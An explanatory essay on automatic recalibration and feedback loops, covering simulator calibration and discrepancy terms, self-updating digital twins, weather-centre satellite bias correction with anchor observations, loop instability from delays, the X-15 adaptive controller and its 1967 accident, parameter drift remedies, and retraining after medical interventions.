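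O'Hagan's second example shows that collecting data over a wider range can improve the estimate of one parameter and worsen that of another. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator gives its temperature as θ₁t exp(−θ₂t), where θ₁ is the initial heating rate and θ₂ controls the cooling, but real cooling is not exponential. With 91 observations between times 0.1 and 1, the estimates are 10.57 for θ₁ (true value 10) and 0.159 for θ₂ (true value 0.413). With 91 observations between 0.4 and 4, the estimate of θ₂ is nearly right at 0.401, but the estimate of θ₁ rises to 12.77 with a standard deviation of only 0.19. An engineer who checked only θ₂ would miss this error and think the calibration had succeeded.

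### What a discrepancy term can and can't fix

In 2001 Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed estimating δ along with the parameters. They treated it as a Gaussian process, a random curve that can take almost any smooth shape and, before any data arrive, is equally likely to lie above or below zero. In the machine example, the line no longer has to fit the curve by itself, because δ makes up the difference. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, are good and improve with more observations.

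The estimate of the efficiency improves much less. Its uncertainty becomes wider, which is more honest, but more data no longer narrow it and it still misses 0.65. The reason is that any slope fits perfectly if δ is free to make up the rest:

| Effort | Real work | With slope 0.65 | With slope 0.565 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.30 − 0.12 | 1.13 + 0.05 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.60 − 0.43 | 2.26 − 0.09 |

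No number of observations can decide between the last two columns, because both add up to the real work. θ and δ are therefore not identifiable, meaning that the data determine their sum but not how to divide it. The division depends on the analyst's prior assumptions. A curve centred on zero makes small discrepancies more plausible than large ones, which pulls the slope towards the best-fitting line and away from the truth.

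Better assumptions about the discrepancy help. An engineer who understands friction would expect the discrepancy to be zero at zero effort, start out flat, and then become more and more negative. O'Hagan expresses this as four conditions, δ(0) = 0, δ′(0) = 0, δ′(0.5) < 0 and δ′(1.5) < 0, where δ′ is the slope of the discrepancy. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan report that only realistic assumptions of this kind recovered the true parameter. The second condition is especially important because it makes the simulator's slope correct at zero effort, and they define the efficiency as the true slope at that point.

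Prediction outside the data is harder still, because it requires knowing how δ behaves where nobody has measured it. O'Hagan calls this "seriously challenging". With the plain Gaussian process, the prediction is still acceptable at an effort of 6 but gets worse at higher efforts, and more data between 0 and 4 don't help. Far from the data, the discrepancy term returns to zero, so the prediction returns to the calibrated line.

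O'Hagan separates physical parameters, which have true values, from tuning parameters, which engineers adjust only to make the output fit. Because a tuning parameter has no true value, fitting it to the data does no harm as long as the simulator is used only within the conditions it was fitted to. An automatic recalibration loop needs to distinguish between the two kinds.

### Digital twins that recalibrate themselves

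Few digital twins are checked much after they go into use. Lucio, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, cite a survey of more than 70 simulation-based twins, only one of which was periodically evaluated after deployment. They also found that diagnosing why a twin and its physical system disagree is difficult with existing methods. Recalibration is usually manual, and the main argument for automating it is that engineers can't keep up.

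*Next-gen digital twins* (Malik and Wicmandy, 2026) makes this case for oil refineries. Malik and Wicmandy work for KBC, which sells the software they describe, and they published the article in PTQ, a trade magazine. In an early 2024 pilot at a complex that processes 400,000 barrels a day, the software gave each twin a health index that combined the gap between predictions and plant data, data quality and calibration history. When the index crossed a threshold, the software started recalibration and notified the engineers. It looked for the parameters that most affected accuracy, tried new values and evaluated the fit on several datasets.

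It is less clear who accepts the result. Malik and Wicmandy write that the software "recommended parameter updates", which suggests that an engineer made the final decision. KBC advertises recalibration "with just a few clicks", so a person still seems to be involved. But they also describe automatic calibration as part of a move towards the autonomous refinery. The benefits they list are projections, including more than 4,000 engineering hours saved per year at a large refinery and $0.5 million to $2 million in extra margin per asset per year.

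Malik and Wicmandy name fouled equipment, ageing catalyst, variable feedstock and drifting instruments as reasons why twins and plants diverge. The first three are changes in the plant, so a twin should follow them. A drifting instrument should be repaired, because recalibrating the twin to it would hide the fault. In a heat exchanger, for example, engineers use a stream's flow and temperature change to calculate the heat transferred. If the flow meter starts to read 5 per cent high, the calculated heat is also 5 per cent too high, and a refit raises the twin's heat-transfer coefficient by the same amount. If deposits have also cut the real coefficient by 5 per cent, the two changes almost cancel and the twin shows a clean exchanger. A trusted meter on the other stream would expose the mismatch, because the heat one stream loses should roughly equal the heat the other gains.

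The data-quality score may catch a meter that fails outright, but a slow, smooth error looks like good data. Malik and Wicmandy argue that their approach preserves the physical meaning of the process variables because its simulator is based on physical principles. The machine with friction gives reason to doubt this, since its only parameter had a clear physical meaning and the fit still gave it the wrong value.

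Sürer, Chen and Shashaani (2025), in *Dynamic Calibration Framework for Digital Twins Using Active Learning and Conformal Prediction*, presented at the 2025 Winter Simulation Conference, have a more precise trigger. For each new batch of measurements, their software uses recent prediction errors to compute an interval that should contain each measurement with a chosen probability. This technique, conformal prediction, doesn't require the errors to follow a particular distribution. After a real change, more measurements fall outside their intervals, and the later intervals widen in response. The software accumulates the excess width in a running total:

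CSₜ = max(0, CSₜ₋₁ + Cₜ − (c̄ + s))

Here Cₜ is the average width at time t, and c̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the widths so far. An alarm goes off when CSₜ exceeds c̄ + 2s. The software then runs the simulator at well-chosen settings and adopts the parameters that fit the measurements taken since the estimated time of the change.

The algorithm puts new parameters into effect without testing them, notifying anyone or requiring approval. It also leaves out δ, which Sürer and colleagues name as an important extension for future work. In their experiment, the "real world" is the simulator itself, sin(10x − 5θ), with added noise and a θ that jumps at four moments, so some value of θ is always exactly right. This fairly tests whether the software detects jumps and finds the new value, which it generally did with three measurements per time step. But it can't show what happens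 when the simulator's formula is wrong.

The experiment shows that a monitor's score can improve because the monitor is failing. With only one measurement per time step, the software didn't detect the jumps accurately. The errors grew, the intervals widened to cover them, and a larger share of measurements fell inside their intervals. Sürer and colleagues call this improvement misleading. A permanent discrepancy could have a similar effect, since intervals based on past errors would widen to include it and no alarm would follow.

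*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate. Its main application is a simulated metal 3D printing process in which the material's properties change gradually. The twin is a neural network that predicts the process, and a controller uses those predictions to choose the next settings. A monitor tracks how each new measurement would shift the network's parameters, and an unusual shift triggers an update. The software then fine-tunes a copy of the network while the controller keeps using the old one.

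It then collects a fresh batch of data and computes, for each prediction, the difference between the two networks' losses:

dₜ = L(new)ₜ − L(old)ₜ

The new network replaces the old one without human approval, but only if the average difference is below zero by a statistically significant margin. To test this, the software draws 10,000 random resamples of the differences, in blocks of three neighbouring values because successive errors are similar. If the new network fails this test, the old one stays and the software collects more data. After three failures in a row, the system can stop and alert a person to investigate.

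The gate delays model replacement. In a smaller test with two sudden changes, the monitor raised the alarm 7 and 13 steps after the change, but the new network took over only after 156 and 163 steps. The controller relied on an outdated model in the meantime. After each replacement, the monitor also needed 700 steps to establish a baseline of normal readings for the new network. Any error that survived the update would become part of that baseline.

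In Chen and colleagues' printing simulation, the controller followed its target more closely and broke fewer limits than with the alternatives they tried. Their test protects against an update that has only memorised the last batch. It offers less protection against discrepancy, because the fresh data come from the same sensors and usually from the same operating conditions. In the machine example, the switch from 0.565 to 0.529 would pass, since 0.529 predicts heavy work better. The printing network's parameters have no physical meaning, so an update can't move them away from a true efficiency, but it could still make predictions worse under conditions that the fresh data don't include.

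### How weather centres correct their satellites

Weather forecasters have dealt with this problem for much longer. Every forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that combines the previous short forecast with new observations. Satellites provide most of the coverage. They measure radiation in wavelength bands called channels, and each channel responds to the temperature, humidity or ozone of a different layer of air. The instruments have systematic errors, or biases, which vary with time, place and viewing angle.

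The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) at first corrected these errors by hand. *A variational approach to satellite bias correction* (McNally et al., 2006) explains that this became impractical as the number of satellite instruments grew from two in early systems, with about 20 channels between them, to about 30 by 2006, with more than 500. ECMWF had to interrupt and restart one reconstruction of past weather many times so that staff could retune the corrections. It replaced manual tuning with variational bias correction, which re-estimates every correction automatically at each analysis, typically every 12 hours.

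It starts from the latest short forecast and calculates what each satellite should have measured if the forecast were right. It describes the bias of each channel with a formula, b(x, β) = Σ βᵢpᵢ(x), whose terms include a constant offset, the viewing angle and properties of the air below. It then searches for the atmospheric state x and the coefficients β that together minimise a penalty, which Dee and Uppala (2008), in *Variational bias correction in ERA-Interim*, write as:

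J(x, β) = (x_b − x)ᵀBₓ⁻¹(x_b − x) + (β_b − β)ᵀB_β⁻¹(β_b − β) + [y − h(x) − b(x, β)]ᵀR⁻¹[y − h(x) − b(x, β)]

The first term penalises departures from the forecast x_b, and the second penalises departures from the previous cycle's coefficients β_b. The third penalises the mismatch between the measurements y and the calculated measurements h(x) after correction. The matrices Bₓ, B_β and R set how much weight each source gets. The best x becomes the start of the next forecast, and the best β becomes the β_b of the next cycle.

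The weakness is in the third term. If an instrument reads 1 kelvin (K) too warm, the method should find a bias of 1 K and subtract it. If the formula h makes the calculated measurement 1 K too warm, the method should find a bias of −1 K, also a useful correction. But if the forecast model makes the air 1 K too warm, the mismatch is again −1 K, and absorbing it in b changes a correct measurement to agree with a wrong model. The source of the error can't be identified from the mismatch alone, so the division between x and β is not identifiable, just as with the machine's slope and discrepancy.

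In a made-up example, the air is at 250 K and the satellite measures it correctly, but the model predicts 252 K at every cycle. Suppose the weights in J assign two fifths of each mismatch to the temperature estimate and one fifth to the correction, and leave the rest as misfit. In the first cycle, the estimate drops to 251.2 K and the correction becomes −0.4 K. That correction reduces the mismatch in the second cycle to 1.6 K. After ten cycles, or five days, the correction is about −1.8 K, so the corrected satellite data read 251.8 K, and the temperature estimate has risen to 251.9 K. The mismatch has shrunk by almost 90 per cent, but the estimate is less accurate than it was on the first day.

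An anchor prevents this. If a weather balloon measured the same air at 250 K and the system gave it enough weight, the temperature estimate would have to stay near 250 K. The satellite reading would then match the estimate, leaving no difference for the correction to absorb. In practice, the main anchors include balloons and radio occultation, which measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites. The carbon dioxide sensor in a room that never gets fresh air has no such reference.

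### Where the corrections worked and where they drifted

With enough anchors, the method can undo human mistakes. ECMWF's earlier scheme was designed to correct satellite data towards the model. In 2005 the balloon data indicated that the model was too cold in the lower stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. The satellite data seemed to match the model, but only because they had already been corrected to agree with it. Attempts to fix this by hand had failed to balance the overlapping channels. When McNally et al. switched on variational correction, it reduced the false correction over several weeks, and the analysis warmed until it agreed much better with the balloon data.

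The method also found real faults in instruments. Dee and Uppala compared its corrections for one channel of a satellite's microwave sensor with the temperature of the warm target that the sensor used to calibrate itself. That temperature changed as the satellite's orbit drifted, and the corrections followed a very similar curve, although the correction software had no information about the target. The channel measured the middle of the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where other observations are plentiful.

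Higher in the atmosphere, observations are fewer and the models are worse. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its particles warmed the lower stratosphere by several degrees. A microwave channel measured this accurately, but the forecast model did not account for the particles and stayed too cold. The system treated part of the difference as instrument bias and raised its correction by about 0.45 K in the tropics, which removed about 15 per cent of a real signal of nearly 3 K. Other data, including balloon measurements, kept the resulting error small.

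The damage was greater in the upper stratosphere, where the model ran too warm and satellites provided almost all the temperature measurements. The correction for one channel grew large, and the analysis took on the model's warm bias. Dee and Uppala noticed that the correction rose and fell with the seasons, in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. That pattern was more likely to come from an error in the model than from a faulty instrument.

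As a remedy, ECMWF left some channels uncorrected, or corrected them only for viewing angle, so that they served as anchors. The approach dates from the late 1990s, when a new microwave instrument, AMSU-A, proved more reliable than the model in the upper stratosphere. McNally et al. call the decision to leave its highest channel uncorrected "rather courageous". In the reconstruction that Dee and Uppala describe, uncorrected data from an older instrument lowered upper-stratospheric temperatures by several degrees, in line with that instrument's measurements.

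Han and Bormann (2016), in *Constrained adaptive bias correction for satellite radiance assimilation*, tested what would happen without that anchor. They let the system correct channel 14, the highest on AMSU-A, from December 2014 to the end of April 2015. The correction drifted to about −2.3 K on one satellite and −1.6 K on another, with no clear sign of levelling off. They considered these values larger than any plausible error in the instruments. They had loosened the limit on how fast β could change, because at normal settings the drift takes about a year to settle, but they didn't expect this to alter where it ended up. (Correcting too fast can also make a loop unstable.)

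The unanchored version looked good on several routine measures. Its short forecasts agreed better with a similar satellite instrument than the anchored version's did. It also scored well on the usual check, in which Han and Bormann compared each system's forecasts with that system's own later analyses, because the forecasts and analyses had drifted together. Independent data were less favourable overall. Radio occultation data suggested that the unanchored version had larger errors above about 40 km. The anchored version agreed better with an independent satellite instrument at some heights and the unanchored version did at others, but that instrument itself has errors of several degrees at the highest levels.

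### Softer limits and better anchors

Leaving a channel uncorrected assumes that its bias is zero, which is rarely quite true. Han and Bormann tried a softer version that adds a fourth term to the penalty:

α² [b(x, β) − b₀]ᵀR_b⁻¹[b(x, β) − b₀]

This penalizes a correction more the further it moves from a prior estimate b₀. They set b₀ to zero and based R_b on an uncertainty of 1.4 K, roughly the accuracy of the instrument's calibration. After some experiments, they set α, which controls the strength of the penalty, to 0.3. The corrections soon settled at about −0.6 K on the first satellite and about zero on the second. Analysed temperatures stayed within about 1 K of the standard system's through most of the upper atmosphere, whereas they differed by up to about 4 K without the penalty.

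The new term serves the same purpose as the engineer's knowledge of friction. The data alone can't determine how much of the mismatch comes from the instrument and how much from the model, so someone has to supply outside knowledge about how wrong the instrument could be. If that knowledge is poor, the limit will be poor too. For AMSU-A, Han and Bormann set b₀ and R_b from knowledge of the calibration, but they had no comparable information for the ozone channels and had to choose values by experiment.

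The ozone channels also show how an anchor can fail. ECMWF had been using one uncorrected channel on each infrared instrument as the anchor for ozone. When Han and Bormann recalculated the expected measurements with newer data on how gases absorb radiation, the apparent bias of one such channel changed by about 0.7 K, even though the instrument and the atmosphere were the same. Han and Bormann therefore put a soft limit on all the ozone channels they used, so that the result no longer depended on a single channel being right.

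Changing anchors also causes problems. In August 1998 the reconstruction switched its upper-stratospheric anchor from the older instrument to AMSU-A. The two instruments respond to somewhat different layers of air, and the system had to adjust the older instrument's data by about 2 K to fit. The global temperature record above roughly 35 km shows a visible step at that point. A researcher who didn't know about the switch could mistake the step for a change in the climate.

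Dee and Uppala wrote in 2008 that nobody knew how much anchoring such a system needs, or of what kind. Francis, Fowler and colleagues gave a partial theoretical answer in *The effective use of anchor observations in variational bias correction* (2023). They showed that anchors work best when they are precise and observe the same quantities as the satellites they constrain. If an anchor observes a different quantity, its information reaches the satellite correction only if the errors in the two quantities are strongly related. Regions with few anchors are therefore more exposed to the model's errors.

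Fowler, Francis and colleagues (2025) found that the timing of anchor observations matters too (*The importance of the timing of anchor observations*). Each analysis fits the model to observations from a period called the window, and a biased model moves further from the truth as the window goes on. An anchor observation near the end of the window reveals this accumulated error. If the anchor observation comes first and the satellite observation later, only the satellite observation reflects the error that builds up in between, and the system can mistake that error for bias in the satellite instrument.

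They tested this on a toy atmosphere of 40 variables with a deliberately large model error and a true satellite bias of 0.5. The corrections were most accurate when the satellite data came halfway through the window and the anchors came at the end. When these times were reversed and the anchors were less precise than the satellite data, the average error in the estimated bias had fallen below −0.5 by the third cycle. An error of −0.5 would mean no correction, so the system was by then moving the satellite data away from the truth on average. More precise anchors slowed the growth of this error considerably.

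When late anchors are very precise, the system matches them by shifting its estimate of the atmosphere at the start of the window to offset the error the model is about to make. This makes the starting estimate less accurate. Fowler and colleagues studied the case where nobody corrects the model's own bias. Correcting it would address the cause, but few centres have managed to do so because it requires a good prior description of a complicated error.

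The value of anchors is also easy to underestimate. Weather centres often rank observations by forecast sensitivity to observation impact, which estimates how much each observation contributed to improving a forecast. In the toy atmosphere, this measure sometimes attributed more of the improvement to the satellites than to the anchors. But when Fowler and colleagues removed half of each in turn, losing anchors always did more harm, and in some arrangements losing half the satellite data made almost no difference. The measure covers only an observation's contribution to one forecast, whereas an anchor also improves the satellite corrections used in later cycles. A weather service that used the ranking to save money could cut the balloons that its satellite corrections depend on.

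When the automatic system was new, McNally et al. warned that its greatest threat might be complacency. They wanted staff to keep checking whether the corrections were physically reasonable and similar to those at other centres. They also planned automatic alerts for corrections that crossed set thresholds. Because such alerts respond to the size of the correction, they could have caught the drift to −2.3 K, which the comparison of forecasts with the system's own analyses missed.

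## Can the correction itself make a system unstable?

A correction can make a system unstable if it is too large for the delay in the loop, even when the monitor reads accurately and the model has the right form. Suppose a loop removes a fraction k of the error e in every period. If it acts on the current error, then

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − k eₜ = (1 − k) eₜ, which dies away only if 0 < k < 2.

If it acts on the error of one period earlier, then

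eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − k eₜ₋₁, which dies away only if 0 < k < 1.

Control engineers call k the gain. With a gain of 1.2 and no delay, an error of 10 becomes −2, then 0.4, and soon vanishes. With a delay of one period, the same gain produces errors of 10, 10, −2, −14, −12, 5 and 19, and the swings keep growing because the loop keeps correcting errors that it has already corrected.

Longer delays lower the limit further. With a delay of d periods, the gain must stay below 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), which is about 0.13 for twelve periods. Suppose a lender waits 12 months to learn which customers default, and every month its software adds the full latest observed error to its prediction, a gain of 1. The software predicts a default rate of 5 per cent, but the true rate jumps to 6 and stays there. When the first outcomes arrive, the prediction rises to the correct 6 per cent. But the outcomes that arrive over the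 next 12 months are for loans scored before that correction, so the software adds another point each month until it predicts 18 per cent. The next swing would take the prediction below zero.

The lender can avoid this by rescoring the old loans with the current model before measuring the error, so that the error reflects the corrections already made. Retraining from scratch on the old loans has the same effect. The model will still be a year behind current conditions, but it won't overshoot. Rescoring is not enough if the predictions change the outcomes, which can cause a hospital's risk predictions to oscillate.

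### A controller that looked for the edge of stability

Engineers met this problem early in adaptive control, the field that adjusts a controller's parameters while the controller is running. One of the first methods, the MIT rule of 1958, moved a parameter θ down the slope of the squared error:

θ̇ = −k e ∇e

Online learning takes a very similar step. In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) recount that engineers soon found the rule could cause instability, especially with enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters.

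Engineers developed adaptive control mainly for aircraft, and the X-15 was an extreme case. NASA and the US Air Force flew this rocket plane from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at 45,000 feet, and it climbed as high as 354,200 feet, where the air is too thin for control surfaces to have much effect. As it descended, the same surface movement quickly had more effect. A controller that damped unwanted rotation therefore needed a high gain at the top and a much lower one in dense air. In two of the three X-15s, the pilot could select the gains. The third, the X-15-3, had Honeywell's MH-96, which adjusted its gains automatically.

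The MH-96 raised its gains until the control loop began to oscillate, then lowered them to keep the oscillation small. It detected oscillation with a filter that passed only one band of frequencies. In a 2008 reconstruction, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, wrote the input to this gain adjustment as:

y = |G_f(s) δ_ad| − k_set

Here δ_ad is the controller's output, G_f is a filter centred on about 0.5 cycles per second, and k_set is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative. The goal was a stable, responsive aircraft, and y was a proxy for it.

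The rule worked well on most flights. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights, on which only two persistent failures affected the system's performance. The greatest benefit came during re-entry, when the MH-96 damped oscillations earlier than the fixed-gain systems did. The designers didn't need precise knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. In the report, a pilot judges the adaptive version "vastly superior" outside the atmosphere and during re-entry.

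But the signal could be wrong in both directions. Electrical noise or the pilot's own movements could resemble oscillation and lower the gain when the aircraft needed it. Large, slow commands could saturate the electronics and keep the filter from detecting a real oscillation, so the gain rose past the safe level. The oscillation then grew until the control surfaces reached their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second, after which it sustained itself in what engineers call a limit cycle. A surface that can't keep up with its commands also adds delay to a loop whose gain is already too high.

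The X-15 used the same tail surfaces to control pitch and roll, so using their full range of movement for one could remove control of the other. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch control was using the full range.

### The last flight of the X-15-3

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, describes the X-15-3 flight of 15 November 1967. The aircraft dropped from its B-52 at 10:30:07, with Major Michael Adams at the controls. One minute later, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began to arc in the thin air, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for the flight computer and instruments, and later the loss of the pitch and roll dampers. Ground controllers acknowledged the problems but kept telling him that he was on track.

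Adams rocked the wings further than planned for an onboard camera, and the nose began to drift to the right. According to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*, the nose was 15 degrees off at peak altitude, and the control room had no heading display. Adams's main attitude instrument was in a mode pilots used only occasionally, and his control movements were consistent with reading it as if it were in its normal mode. At 10:33:05 he switched to steering directly with small rockets. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 at that point, but the evidence indicates he forgot.

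At 10:34:01 he radioed that he was in a spin. The aircraft came out of it at 10:34:30, upside down in a steep dive at 118,000 feet. According to the biography, he still had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. Seven seconds after the spin ended, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle and drove the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

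Dydek and colleagues modelled the electrical fault as a sudden 80 per cent loss of control effectiveness on the right tail surface. Their simulated aircraft drifted off heading, paused at around 15 degrees, left its planned path near the peak and began to spin. Its adaptive gain went into a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. They attribute the missing recovery to piloting techniques that their model did not cover.

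The 80 per cent loss was an assumption, so the simulation shows that such a fault could have caused much of the sequence, but not that it did. The simulation also lacks the recovery, which matters because in the real flight the destructive oscillation began after the spin had ended. When Dydek and colleagues gave the simulated aircraft a modern adaptive controller and the same fault, it completed its manoeuvre. They conclude that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, but one simulated manoeuvre with one chosen fault can't support a claim that broad.

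*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), a later NASA review, describes the accident as the only loss of a crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Barshi and colleagues, three of whom worked on that review, trace the accident to an experiment that managers had not required anyone to test for high-altitude conditions. They say the proximate cause was that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams to control problems and erroneous data. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared.

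The later analysis lists the MH-96 among the contributing factors because engineers already knew that it tended to go into limit cycles near maximum gain. The oscillation it caused produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. The original accident board had put more weight on Adams, citing distraction, a misread display and possible vertigo. The later analysis found that he had no reliable control during the electrical disturbance and an extremely high workload afterwards. The controller probably didn't start the accident, but it prevented him from making a final recovery.

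Engineers could have predicted the limit cycle with methods available at the time. In NASA's article *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, Jeb Orr, one of the reviewers, recommends describing-function analysis. This method approximates how a nonlinear part, such as an actuator with a speed limit, responds to a steady wave, so that an engineer can calculate when the loop will sustain an oscillation. Orr says that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed this case.

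### Parameters that wander

From the 1960s, researchers replaced the MIT rule with update rules that came with a proof of stability. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure of the system's total error that the update can never increase. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that these rules still failed to guarantee stability when the system had small outside disturbances or behaviour that the model left out. One consequence is parameter drift, in which a controller's parameters move away from good values because the data contain too little information to keep them there.

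For example, suppose an aircraft turns at 5 degrees per second for each unit of control input u. The software estimates this number as θ and updates it every second with the rule θ̇ = −e u, where e is the predicted turning rate minus the measured one. The sensor reads 0.1 too low, so:

e = (θ − 5)u + 0.1

In hard manoeuvres, with u at 1, the estimate settles at 4.9, which is close enough. In calm flight, with u at 0.01, the error reaches zero only when θ is −5, so the estimate slowly moves toward that value. After an hour the estimate has fallen to about 2 and the error has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.07, which a monitor tracking the error would report as an improvement.

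When the aircraft has to manoeuvre, a controller that divides by θ to work out its commands moves the surfaces 2.5 times too far. If it was designed to remove the whole error in one step, its real gain is 2.5, above the limit of 2 for a loop without delay, and the aircraft begins to oscillate. The oscillation provides plenty of information, so the estimate may recover quickly and then drift again in the next calm period. Engineers call these episodes bursting.

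The condition that prevents drift of this kind is persistent excitation, which means that the inputs keep varying enough to determine every parameter. For inputs φ, it requires that over every time window of some length T,

∫ φφᵀ dt ≥ αI

for some fixed α above zero, where I is the identity matrix. In the example, this just means that the average of u² must not get too small. An engineer can add deliberate test movements to the inputs, but these disturb the flight. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this conflict between probing and caution to work by Feldbaum in 1960. A fraud model that keeps retraining through months with almost no fraud has a similar shortage of information.

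An adaptive autopilot can perform well even while its gains drift. *Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation* (2023) compares four adaptive autopilots on a simulated quadcopter. All four followed the planned path about equally well, and better than a fixed autopilot. But in the one without protection against drift, the gains wandered and the aircraft's pitch oscillated rapidly. The other three used different versions of a dead zone, which reduced both problems.

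### Four ways to stop the drift

A dead zone stops the learning when the error is small, |e| ≤ e₀. With e₀ at 0.15, the estimate in the example would stay at 5. But real errors smaller than e₀ also go uncorrected. A drift threshold in a retraining loop involves the same tradeoff.

Leakage constantly pulls the parameter towards a trusted value θ₀:

θ̇ = −e u − σ(θ − θ₀)

With θ₀ at 5 and σ at 0.001, the estimate would settle at about 4.1 instead of moving towards −5. Han and Bormann's soft limit on satellite corrections works in much the same way, as does a penalty for moving a retrained model's weights too far from the old ones. Leakage can also erase what the system has learned correctly. If damage to the aircraft had lowered the true value to 3, the estimate would drift slowly back towards 5 during calm flight.

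Projection keeps the parameters inside a fixed range. With a range of 4 to 6, the estimate would stop at 4. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that projection prevented drift in experiments but no well-defined procedure exists for choosing the range. It suggests running several experiments without projection to see how far the parameters move. This helps only if those experiments include the conditions the system will later face and the parameters don't drift during them.

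A fixed fallback controller limits how much depends on the learned part:

u = u_fixed + u_adaptive

The modern controller that Dydek and colleagues simulated has a fixed part, which can fly the undamaged aircraft alone, and an adaptive part, which only adds to the fixed part's commands. The fixed part uses gains prepared for ten points along the planned flight path. The adaptive part has a form of leakage that acts only when its parameters exceed a set size. In a retraining loop, the equivalent of the fixed part is a tested older model kept ready to take over.

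These remedies have also helped in real aircraft. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes a NASA and Boeing programme that flew a modified F-15B with a learning neural network in its controller from 2006 to 2008. The network improved pitch control when the aircraft had structural damage. With faults in the control surfaces, the results ranged from a slight improvement to occasional rolling oscillations, to which the pilot's own corrections contributed. The engineers then added dead zones and a factor that shrank the network's weights, and changed the network's inputs. Results published in 2009 were much better, but the improvement can't be credited to any one of these changes because they were made together.

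### Limits that engineers set before the flight

The MH-96 had upper and lower limits on its gain, but the safe gain changed with the density of the air. A maximum that was harmless near the edge of space was far too high at lower altitudes. The MH-96 also had fixed-gain channels running in parallel, but these protected only against too little gain.

On the Space Launch System, NASA's large Moon rocket, the limits on the controller's gain change during the flight. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) explains that engineers calculate a schedule of gains for the whole ascent, and the adaptive part multiplies the scheduled gain by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor rises when the rocket responds sluggishly, falls when the software detects rapid oscillation, and otherwise gradually returns to 1. Unlike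 the MH-96, which kept raising its gain until it detected oscillation, this controller returns to a design that engineers have already checked.

The range from 0.5 to 2 matches a common rule that a launch vehicle should stay stable if its gain halves or doubles. NASA's engineers also examined what would happen if the adaptive part needlessly changed the gain on a healthy rocket. In a simplified model, this used up some of the stability margin. In their ordinary simulations, the fixed controller handled nearly everything and the adaptive part hardly acted, so they added more extreme cases to make it respond strongly. The mathematical proof covered raising the gain and returning it to normal, but not lowering it in response to oscillation. In separate tests, an F/A-18 jet imitated the rocket on more than 100 trajectories.

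The MH-96 changed its gains too quickly for a person to approve each change. When corrections are this fast, people have to set limits in advance and test how the loop responds to a wrong signal. The operator of a fast retraining loop could run such a test by replaying old data, releasing each outcome only after its real delay, and adding false drift to see how far the model moves. These checks also go out of date. The motor that arced on the X-15-3 had flown before without trouble, but only at lower altitudes.

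Switching to a fallback needs the same preparation. Barshi and colleagues think Adams would probably have prevented the limit cycle if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control. But that safeguard relied on a pilot to remember it while he was overloaded and his instruments were failing.

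## What happens when the system changes the data it learns from?

When people act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes the model later trains on, and retraining can undo the predictions' benefits. Suppose a hospital's model identifies 1,000 patients a year with a 40 per cent risk of a serious complication. Doctors treat everyone who scores above 20 per cent, and the treatment cuts their risk to 10 per cent. That year, 100 of these patients have the complication instead of 400.

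The monitor compares the predicted 40 per cent with the observed 10 per cent and raises an alarm. The loop retrains on the latest year, and the new model predicts a 10 per cent risk for similar patients. A gate that tests both models on recent records accepts the new one because its prediction matches the observed rate. Doctors stop treating these patients, and 400 of them have the complication the next year. The monitor raises another alarm, the score returns to 40 per cent and treatment resumes. The hospital averages 250 complications a year, compared with 100 if it had kept the first model.

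The records are correct. Patients whom the model flags and doctors treat do have a 10 per cent risk. But doctors need to know the risk for patients they leave untreated, and the hospital collects no data on that in the first year of treatment. Rescoring the old cases, which fixed the lender's overshoot, doesn't help here because treatment has changed the outcomes.

### Updating after an intervention

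Liley, Emerson and colleagues studied this problem in general in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2021), with influenza as one example. Vaccination lowers the risk of infection, so a risk assessment made afterwards could suggest that nobody needs the vaccine.

In their model, time passes in rounds. In each round, a hospital records its patients' characteristics, scores them with the previous round's model, intervenes and then observes the outcomes. The main assumptions are:

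- Each round has new patients from the same population, and the causes of the outcome don't change.
- A higher score leads to more intervention, and more intervention leads to lower risk.
- Each new model trains only on the latest round, using characteristics recorded before the intervention.
- The new model fits those data perfectly, so small samples and poor statistics play no part.

For patients with given characteristics, the new score ρₑ then depends only on the previous one:

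ρₑ = h(ρₑ₋₁)

The function h slopes downward because a higher score leads to more treatment and so a lower risk. At exactly one score, z₀, the resulting risk equals the score, so h(z₀) = z₀. Liley and colleagues proved that if the slope of h at z₀ is −1 or steeper, the scores never settle unless they start at z₀. They end up alternating between two values. If treatment and risk change little enough with the score, the scores do settle. The hospital's 20 per cent cut-off makes h jump, which the theorem's smoothness assumption excludes, but the jump has the same effect as a very steep slope.

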